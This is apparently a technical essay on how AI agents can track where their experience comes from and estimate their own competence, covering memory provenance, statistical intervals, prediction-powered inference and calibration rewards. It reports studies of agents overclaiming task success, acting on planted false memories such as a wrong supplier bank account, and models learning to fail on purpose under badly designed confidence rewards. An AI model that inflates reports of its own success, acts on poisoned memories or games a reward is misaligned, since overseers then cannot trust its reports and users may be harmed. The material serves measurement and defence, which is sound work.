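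No published agent appears to combine training on everything, labeling every source, and basing its competence estimate on real outcomes alone. The scheme above therefore combines tested parts, but nobody has measured whether the whole makes an agent's estimates more accurate. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in language agents, also describes tests of parts such as source attribution and stale-memory removal as underdeveloped.

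### Labels lost in a summary

Agents with long histories have to shorten them, and the shorter version often leaves out who established each fact. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, a hedged remark that a user called Alice had become an administrator. Both rewrote it as a plain fact every time, while a store that kept remarks word for word never did.

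The memory's wording then changed what agents did. Five models granted 81% of access requests when the memory described Alice as an administrator without qualification, and between 0% and 40% when it included the word "probably". In a similar test, adding an "unverified" tag to a confident statement made no difference for two of the five models. The three models tested with an accurate staff directory to check against made every decision correctly. An agent should likewise check a competence figure in its notes against the original outcomes before relying on it.

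Software can also compare each note with its source before storing it. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) does this mainly with word lists. On text not used to build them, the lists found 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions, and a language model examining one sentence at a time found 15 to 17 percentage points more. Lost hedges and attributions accounted for 55% of the faulty notes in conversational hearsay but only 7% in business email, where most faulty notes contained unsupported additions. Developers should therefore find out which errors occur in their own notes before choosing a check.

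Summaries can also make an agent underrate itself. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) took a session in which a coding agent had worked out how to solve its task but had not started building. They then had the agent's software shorten the history and continued the session many times. In 26 of 35 model-written summaries, the model stated flatly that the approach was impossible. The agent returned to its plan in 13 of the 35 runs with model-written summaries, compared with all 15 runs where the full history was kept.

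It did so in 24 of 35 runs with a method that kept the agent's visible words in order and included an instruction to separate earlier claims from evidence. With the same method without that instruction, it did so in 20 of 35 runs, a difference that could be chance. Keeping the original words may therefore matter more than adding advice about them, although this was a single coding task.

When software merges records, a cautious rule is to label the result with the least real source among its parts. A summary such as "90% success over 1,000 attempts" would count as imagined because 990 of those attempts were. This prevents inflation but also hides the ten real grasps, so the counter should use the original entries and never the summary.

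Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, measured a drawback of a similar rule. Six models worked as simulated office assistants, and merged memories took the lowest trust level of their parts. When a user's answer was merged with a note from an outside document, it became untrusted and later expired, so the more careful models asked again. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, 80 of 155 exchanges with the user were about a detail the user had already supplied. Forbidding merges between trusted and untrusted memories removed the problem.

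### Sources mixed in the weights

A neural network's weights can't preserve labels showing where each training item came from. DreamerV3 trains its critic on imagined trajectories, and Gao and colleagues note that real trajectories also provide targets for it. As with Dyna, nobody can split the resulting values into a real part and an imagined part. Nor can anyone split a language model's stated confidence by source after it has trained on a mixture of human text, checked answers and its own guesses.

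The remedy is a separate estimator that learns only from real outcomes. DreamLedger uses a small network to predict from the world model's internal state whether a claim will turn out to be correct. The network trains only on claims that execution has confirmed or refuted, and the software prevents this training from changing the world model. The warehouse robot could use a similar network to predict from the policy's internal state before a grasp whether the scale will register a box.

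The estimator still depends on generated experience, because its input is the internal state of a network trained on imagined grasps. That network may represent two situations identically even when they differ in reality. Ten grasps are also far too few to train the estimator, so the robot would do better with a plain count at first. Stated confidence can still be useful as one input if real outcomes determine its weight. DreamLedger uses the world model's own confidence this way.

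### Verdicts and labels the agent writes itself

A complete log is still wrong if it records the agent's own verdict as an independent one. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents' claims of completion with the results of 361 computer tasks.

| | Qwen3.7-plus | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed success | 331 | 214 |
| Claims that were wrong | 64 | 118 |
| Success rate if claims counted as outcomes | 92% | 59% |
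| Actual success rate | 80% | 31% |

The stronger agent never reported a failure, while the weaker one reported 142. One agent's overestimate is 12 points and the other's is 28, so subtracting a fixed margin from every agent's claims would not work.

A separate judge helps only if it can see the evidence. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), a judge model often accepted false progress when the measure of success was hidden from it, but made no such errors when it could check the work itself to see whether it met the requirements. The agent's own verdicts were uninformative in both cases because the agent accepted everything.

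A self-written verdict can also look more official after being stored in memory and retrieved. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) describes an agent that stores an unchecked claim and later gets it back, still unchecked, as a tool result with a record number and a timestamp. Software that sorts evidence by format would file the claim with real measurements. Tether's writing rule avoids this by recording a pass only when the verification tool itself returned one.

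Lessons drawn from real outcomes need their own label for the same reason. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to pay for a booking change with travel certificates, which the rules forbid. When the payment fails, the agent stores advice to try the steps in a different order. The agent made up this advice, even though the rejection was real. The paper's system has other models write the lesson and stores it only if all the reviewers agree.

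The environment can protect the labels by writing them to an append-only log, in which nobody can alter or delete earlier entries. The scale would send each reading straight to the log, and the robot could read the entries but not add any. Yang's proposal follows this principle by having outside services write the authoritative fields and the language model only interpret them.

An append-only log offers little protection if the agent can write to it. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models answered questions from a store and added their answers to it for 150 steps. The store began with nine false records out of ten, and in 47% of the first runs it was still mostly false at the end. Marking where records came from helped only when the marks correlated with the truth. Admitting only answers that agreed with the majority left the store about 99% false.

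Adding 15 correct records from outside reduced the share of stores with mostly false records to 20% when they arrived early, but only to 40% when they arrived late. These figures apply when records are drawn at random, and a different retrieval method changed the results considerably. Even so, careful checking seems most useful for an agent's first entries, before it starts copying them.

### Showing a label and enforcing it

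Agents don't reliably follow labels, even accurate ones. In Motwani's experiment, some documents contained planted falsehoods, such as a wrong bank account for a supplier. Without labels, Claude Haiku 5.5 later acted on 2% of these falsehoods and Llama 4 Maverick on 93%, with the other four models in between. When the models could see which memories came from outside, the share fell to 1% or less for four of them but was still 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama. When the surrounding software enforced the labels, planted falsehoods succeeded only if the simulated user approved them by mistake.

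Models also tend not to check the source records behind a memory. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, let sixteen models inspect two source records before making a decision that depended on an outdated memory. They checked that memory's source in about one episode in five, and about three quarters of their decisions followed the outdated information. Assigning one of the two checks to that memory's source removed most of these errors.

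The competence counter doesn't rely on the model. Ordinary code reads the labels and selects what to count, and the agent receives only the resulting figure. The agent could still report a higher figure to a user, so the user should be able to see the counter directly.

### Unmarked text and outdated results

Text from the web usually comes with no record of whether a person or a model wrote it, so the safest entry for its source is "unknown". The counter leaves these items out because they contain no verified attempt by the agent. This protects the competence estimate, but the training data may still include large amounts of generated text.

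Records of real outcomes go out of date when the agent changes, so expiring them by version works better than expiring them by date. Motwani's software deleted untrusted memories after 20 sessions, which removed legitimate facts along with planted ones. A robot that has not changed in a month should keep its record until it receives a new policy, when it needs a new record. The counter above starts that new record without deleting the old one, because each version has its own key.

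What counts as a new version is less clear. New weights count, and so does a different gripper. But a language agent with a memory changes slightly after every task, so a strict rule would leave it with one result per version. Tether's strictness causes a similar problem on a smaller scale. It withdraws a verdict whenever any item the verdict relies on has a newer version, even if the older version still passes, and repeats the withdrawal at every later reading. Engineers could instead freeze the agent's memory during tests and start a new count after any update that might affect performance.

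### Borderline cases

| Experience | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Attempt in a hand-built physics simulator | in a separate count for that simulator |
| Stored real grasp used 100 times in training | once |
| Real movements replayed in a world model | not at all, because the consequences are imagined |
| Real grasp that a person had to rescue | as a failure to work unaided |
| Real grasp with an easier goal assigned afterwards | once, against the original goal |
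| Real grasp judged by another company's language model | in a separate count until someone has measured the judge's errors |

A hand-built simulator is independent of the agent, so its results are real outcomes for an agent that will work in that simulator. For the warehouse robot, they are indirect evidence, because the simulator's programmers may have made plastic too easy to grip. Engineers sometimes adjust a simulator to match recordings, which makes it more like a learned world model. Labeling each result with the simulator's name and version lets the robot use it without counting it as a lift in the warehouse.

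Some real attempts never get a clear result. DreamLedger leaves a claim pending if the outcome stays out of view, and discards outcomes when it can't tell the model's error from a sensor's. That is reasonable for judging a world model, but it could inflate a success rate. Suppose that out of ten grasps, six succeed, two fail and the scale jams on the other two. Dropping the jammed attempts gives 75%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. If boxes jam the scale because the robot drops them badly, the lower end is more likely. The agent should therefore open a log entry before each attempt, so that unresolved attempts stay on record.

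The success criterion can also make an accurate record misleading. Li and colleagues report contact noise of about 3.4 cm in their manipulation task, so a tolerance of 2.5 cm would make even an accurate world model fail about half the time. Engineers should set the criterion in advance and save it with the verdict, so that a change in tolerance isn't mistaken for a change in competence.

Labels take up little space, but obtaining independent verdicts and acting on the labels are larger burdens. With no attacker present, Motwani's enforced rules left 14% of requests unfinished without the user's involvement, including for three models that had completed every request unaided. For the robot, the main burden is making real attempts. If engineers retrain it every night, it starts each morning with no real attempts counted. They can reduce this burden by changing the policy only at scheduled releases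 and running real trials on each release before deploying it.

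## Estimating competence from a small number of real outcomes

Suppose the engineers stop training the warehouse robot's policy 7 and test it on 100 boxes drawn at random from the day's orders. The scale registers 58 of them. The estimated success rate is 58%, and its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is

√( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.58 × 0.42 / 100 ) = 4.9 points

### Intervals and the number of trials

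The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 48% to 68%. It assumes normally distributed errors, which is a poor approximation in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, simulated thousands of small tests with known success rates. With 100 trials, the interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer trials. After ten successes in ten attempts, the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, even though the agent could still fail.

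They recommend either the Beta distribution used earlier for the ten grasps or the Wilson interval. For k successes in n trials, the 95% Wilson interval is

[ k + 1.92 ± 1.96 √( k(n − k)/n + 0.96 ) ] / (n + 3.84)

Ten successes in ten then give an interval of 72% to 100%. The 58 successes in 100 give 48% to 67%, so the choice of method matters little there.

Halving the margin of error on an estimated success rate takes four times as many trials. At a success rate near 60%, a margin of 10 points either way takes about 92 trials, 5 points takes about 370 and 2 points about 2,300. Decisions are harder when the true rate is close to the threshold. In the earlier example, a lift is worth attempting if its success rate is above 75%. If the robot's true rate were 80%, about 246 trials would give a margin of 5 points, but the bottom of the interval would be above 75% only about half the time.

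These counts assume independent trials. A hundred grasps of the same ten boxes provide less information than a hundred grasps of different boxes, because grasps of an awkward box fail repeatedly. If results on the same box have a correlation of 0.3, the hundred grasps provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for such clusters also fails in small samples, and they suggest a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate.

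### Fresh trials for the chosen policy

The optimizer's curse applies to real trials too. It is reasonable to choose the policy with the best score, but that score is a poor estimate of the policy's success rate. Kieto found this when the game policy that had scored best did worse on games that weren't used to choose it.

The remedy is held-out testing, in which the engineers choose a policy with one set of trials, freeze it, and estimate its success rate from a new set. If they dislike the result, change the policy and run it on the same boxes again, those boxes are no longer held out, because they helped select the policy. Testing until the running average looks good and then stopping also selects for a high estimate, unless the engineers use a statistical method designed for early stopping.

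Engineers who can't collect a second set can widen the intervals instead. If they compare ten policies using 99.5% intervals, all ten intervals will be correct at least 95% of the time, so the chosen policy's interval is safe to report. Each is about 43% wider than an ordinary 95% interval.

### Correcting imagined trials with real ones

Imagined trials can still make the estimate more precise if the engineers measure the world model's error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. For a success rate, it works like this:

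1. Before each of the 100 real grasps, a camera photographs the box.
2. The world model runs the same policy from each photograph, which gives 100 pairs of imagined and real results.
3. The world model also runs the policy from photographs of 10,000 other boxes from the same orders.
4. The engineers take the success rate in the 10,000 and subtract the average overestimate in the 100 pairs.

Suppose the policy succeeds in 80% of the 10,000 imagined trials, and the pairs come out as follows.

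| | Real success | Real failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined success | 56 | 20 | 76 |
| Imagined failure | 2 | 22 | 24 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The world model predicted success in 20 trials that failed and failure in 2 that succeeded, so it overestimated the success rate by 18 points. The corrected estimate is 80% − 18% = 62%. This is higher than the 58% from the real trials because the 100 boxes look slightly harder than average. In imagination, the policy succeeded on 76% of them, compared with 80% of the larger set.

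If Y is the real result and f the imagined one, each counted as 1 or 0, the variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(f − Y) / n + Var(f) / N

where n is the number of pairs and N the number of extra imagined trials. The first variance is the share of pairs that disagree minus the square of the average gap, or 0.22 − 0.18² = 0.1876. The second is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The standard error is therefore

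√( 0.1876/100 + 0.16/10,000 ) = 4.35 points

compared with 4.94 from the real trials alone. The 95% interval runs from about 53% to 71%. To reach the same precision without the world model, the engineers would need about 129 real grasps, so the 10,000 imagined trials are worth about 29 real ones. Pooling everything would have given 79.8% with a standard error of 0.4 points.

More imagined trials would hardly help. They shrink only the second term, and with infinitely many the standard error would still be 4.33 points.

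### When the gain vanishes

With many imagined trials, the correction helps only if Var(f − Y) is smaller than Var(Y). Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, write the same condition as

Var(f) < 2 Cov(Y, f)

where the covariance measures how far real and imagined results rise and fall together. If the pairs had contained 23 false successes and 5 false failures, the average gap would still be 18 points but the gain would be gone. A world model that showed success every time would add nothing. One that showed success at random 80% of the time would raise the standard error to about 6.4 points.

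Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, guard against this by giving the imagined results a weight λ:

estimate = real rate + λ × (imagined rate in the large set − imagined rate in the pairs)

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [ (1 + n/N) × Var(f) ]

A weight of 0 leaves out the world model, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. In the example, the weight λ is about 0.74, the estimate is 61%, and the standard error is 4.1 points. With enough data, the weighted estimate is at least as precise as an estimate from the real trials alone.

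That guarantee can fail in small samples, because the engineers have to estimate the weight from the same few pairs. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that for normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation between predictions and real results is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. This threshold is 0.10 for 100 pairs and 0.35 for 10. The example's correlation of 0.57 is above both, but the thresholds are only a rough guide here because grasp results, which are either success or failure, aren't normally distributed.

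The correlation that matters is between predicted and real outcomes across individual trials of one policy. Tu and colleagues measured their 0.983 correlation across the average success rates of six policies, and that kind of correlation can be high even when the world model often gets single attempts wrong. In the earlier example, the world model that turns half of all failures into successes has a perfect correlation across policies, but its trial-by-trial correlation is only 0.61 for the policy that succeeds 60% of the time.

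### Two ways to spoil the correction

The 100 boxes must be a random sample of the boxes the estimate is meant to cover. If an operator picks boxes that look easy, the measured error will be the world model's error on easy boxes. Song and colleagues tested a severe version of this selection bias on housing data by making expensive houses more likely to enter the trusted sample. Every method they tried gave biased answers, including the standard one that uses no predictions.

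The world model must also not have been trained on the paired grasps. If it has, it will reproduce those grasps better than others, and the correction will be too small. Song and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 outside records plus the 1,000 records they used for the correction. For three of the four quantities they estimated, the 90% intervals contained the true value only 47% to 54% of the time. When they left the correction records out of training, this rose to about 90%. The problem also disappeared when the training set included the correction records but had 23,000 outside records, so a few overlapping grasps in a very large training set may do little harm.

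When trusted data are too scarce to reserve some only for testing, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) rotates which part is held out of training. The engineers could split the 100 grasps into five groups, train five world models, each on four of the groups, and measure each model's error on the remaining group. This makes better use of the data than a single split. In Song and colleagues' tests, though, when the predictions were weak, the resulting intervals were sometimes wider than those from the trusted data alone.

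### The method on a real robot arm

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. The system, SureSim, pairs each real trial with a run in a physics simulator, using a 3D model of the same object. Each attempt received a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp.

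| Policy and starting positions | Correlation in the pairs | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one task | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General-purpose policy, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General-purpose policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | none |

Each test used 60 pairs. For the first policy, 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. For the second, the interval stopped shrinking after about 500. The third row has the same robot, policy and simulator as the second but leaves out the hardest starting position. The robot did well from all three remaining positions, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that were left. An engineer therefore has to measure the correlation again for each new test.

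Badithela and colleagues raised the correlation between simulated and real results without running more real trials. They gave the policy the same random seed in simulation and in the real trials, and averaged the simulated result over 20 starting positions within a 2-centimetre square. One assumption held only approximately, because the extra simulated objects came from a public library rather than the collection that supplied the real ones. They tested physics simulators and left learned video models to future work.

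### Estimates from logged data

Sometimes the engineers want to know how policy 8 would do before it has made any real grasps. Doubly robust evaluation uses the records of an older policy. For a task with a single decision, the estimate is the average over the log of

predicted success of the new policy's action + w × (real result − predicted success of the logged action)

where w is the probability that the new policy would take the logged action divided by the probability that the old one did. The predictions can come from a world model. "Doubly robust" means that the estimate approaches the truth if either the predictions or the recorded probabilities are right. Prediction-powered inference is a close relative in which the engineers decide at random which trials to run for real, and so know the probabilities exactly.

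The method depends on overlap between the policies. If policy 7 pressed boxes against the side of the bin in 10% of its grasps and policy 8 always does, each of those grasps gets a weight of 10, and only about 10 of every 100 records are useful. If policy 7 never did it, the log contains no real evidence about that technique. In tasks with many steps the weights multiply, so 20 steps that are each twice as likely under the new policy give a weight of about a million. The method works best for small changes to a policy that already varies its actions.

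### Rewarding truthful confidence

A success rate describes an average over many tasks. To decide which box to leave for a person, the robot needs a confidence for each one, and training can supply it if the reward favours honesty. The Brier score, introduced earlier, does. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and the agent states q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

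The agent controls only the first term, which is zero when q = p. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules. Using the plain gap between confidence and result as the score would train the agent to exaggerate. For an attempt that succeeds 60% of the time, the average penalty would be 0.48 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier penalty to the usual reward for a correct answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

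reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. The expected reward is p² − (q − p)². An honest model therefore earns p², which grows with p, so its best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance. For a 60% answer, stating 60% earns 0.36 and stating 90% earns 0.27.

The model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 20,000 questions that require facts from several passages, with some of the needed passages removed. The last column averages calibration error over six other question sets.

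| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same, plus a second model that judges the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Telling the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty left the calibration error at 0.34, while RLCR without that reasoning reached 0.09. In a separate run on mathematics, RLCR cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10 at almost the same accuracy. But the error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, so near-perfect calibration on the training task does not guarantee good calibration on other tasks.

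### Rewards that make failure pay

If the Brier penalty counts double, an honest model's expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. The model would then do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and state 0% confidence, for a reward of zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models learn to do this. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model on a similar set of questions with missing passages.

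| Reward | Deliberate failure pays when p is | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | never | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty | below 50% | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | below 65% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier penalty only | below 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the double penalty, the model lost the largest share of its correct answers on hard questions, where failing on purpose is most often advantageous. It sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The double penalty did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another.

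Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that keep honesty optimal but penalize small errors in one direction more than the other. Across three models, these rewards mostly shifted confidence in the intended direction. They could help when some mistakes are worse than others, as with the robot, which loses three times as much for dropping a box as it earns for lifting one.

The training algorithm can make a model overconfident even when the reward favors calibration. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict chance events with a logarithmic scoring rule. Models trained with GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares several answers to the same question, became highly overconfident, while models trained with two other algorithms were well calibrated. The overconfidence came from a step in which GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards in each group.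 Tan and colleagues left that step out.

A scoring rule also depends on accurate verdicts. The database agent described earlier approved 85% of its answers, although only 60% were right. A Brier penalty based on its own approvals would train it towards an average confidence of 85%. The method also needs many graded attempts. With 100 real grasps, the engineers could fit a simple correction to the robot's stated confidence, but they would need further grasps to check it.

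### Rare failures

Estimating a robot's failure rate takes many attempts when failures are rare. After n attempts without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. A hundred grasps without a failure therefore show only that the rate is probably below 3%, and lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

Imagined trials can't fill this gap. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that 100 pairs contain no real failure. If the world model also predicts no failures in those pairs, both the correction and its estimated error are zero. The formula then leaves the imagined failure rate unchanged, even though no pair has tested whether the world model can predict a failure.

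Engineers can still use a world model to choose which cases to test. Suppose it predicts that grasps are likely to fail on torn wrapping, and torn boxes make up 2% of orders. The engineers test grasps on 50 torn boxes and 50 others, and 10 grasps fail, all on torn boxes. Torn boxes then contribute about 0.02 × 20% = 0.4 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The other boxes could still contribute almost 6 points, because 50 successful grasps are too few to rule out a failure rate of that size. The engineers have found a fault they can fix, but they can only put an upper limit on the overall failure rate.

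### Shifting tasks and changing agents

A measured success rate depends on the mix of tasks in the test. If the robot lifts 80% of small boxes and 40% of large ones, it succeeds 60% of the time when half the boxes are large and 48% when four fifths are. Engineers can recalculate the rate for a new mix without new trials if they have tested every type of box and the success rate for each type has not changed. None of these methods can guarantee a success rate for a type the robot has never handled until real trials begin.

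A change in the agent is harder to correct for. Provenance records keep each version's results separate, but a new version then starts with no results. Engineers can measure the change efficiently by testing the old and new versions on the same boxes. Suppose the results differ on 12 of 100 boxes, with the new version succeeding on 9 of those and the old version on 3. The improvement is 6 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.4 points. The standard error would be about 7 points if the engineers had used separate sets of boxes.

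Older results can also serve as a prior, given less weight the more the agent has changed. The resulting interval depends on a judgment about that weight. If the agent learns after every task, a strict interval applies only to a frozen copy of it. A running average of recent results measures earlier versions of the agent, so it will be too high if the agent is getting worse.

### Late outcomes and tasks without a verdict

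Some failures show up late, such as a box that reaches the belt but that the customer later finds crushed. As with the grasps that jammed the scale, leaving out results that haven't arrived yet can bias the success rate. Customers with crushed boxes may write sooner than others, which would make the early success rate too low, while damage that takes weeks to notice would make it too high.

Engineers can avoid this by estimating the rate only from deliveries old enough that nearly all their results are in. For recent deliveries, they can treat the scale's reading as a prediction and correct it using the older deliveries, as they would with imagined trials. This works as long as the scale's errors have not changed in the meantime. Without that assumption, they can only give a range until the late results arrive. One end of the range counts every missing result as a failure, and the other counts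 every one as a success.

For tasks such as writing a business plan, there may never be a result to check. People can rate a random sample of the plans, and a language model can rate all of them. Song and colleagues list this as a use of prediction-powered inference, which uses the human ratings to correct the model's. This gives a sound estimate of the average human rating, though that rating may not reflect whether the plans would have worked.

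Without external feedback, engineers can only check whether a model is consistent with itself. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing and training models on groups of related answers. A model should give the same answer to a question and its paraphrase, and it should describe its own behaviour accurately. Its confidence in mutually exclusive answers should total no more than 100%. Even after RLCR training, Damani and colleagues' model often exceeded that total on unfamiliar questions.

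A failed consistency check shows that something is wrong even when no one knows the right answer. Passing is much weaker evidence that the answers are right, since a model can be consistently wrong. Pres and colleagues recommend also keeping a training objective tied to correct answers, because a model trained only for consistency could pass the checks with trivial answers.
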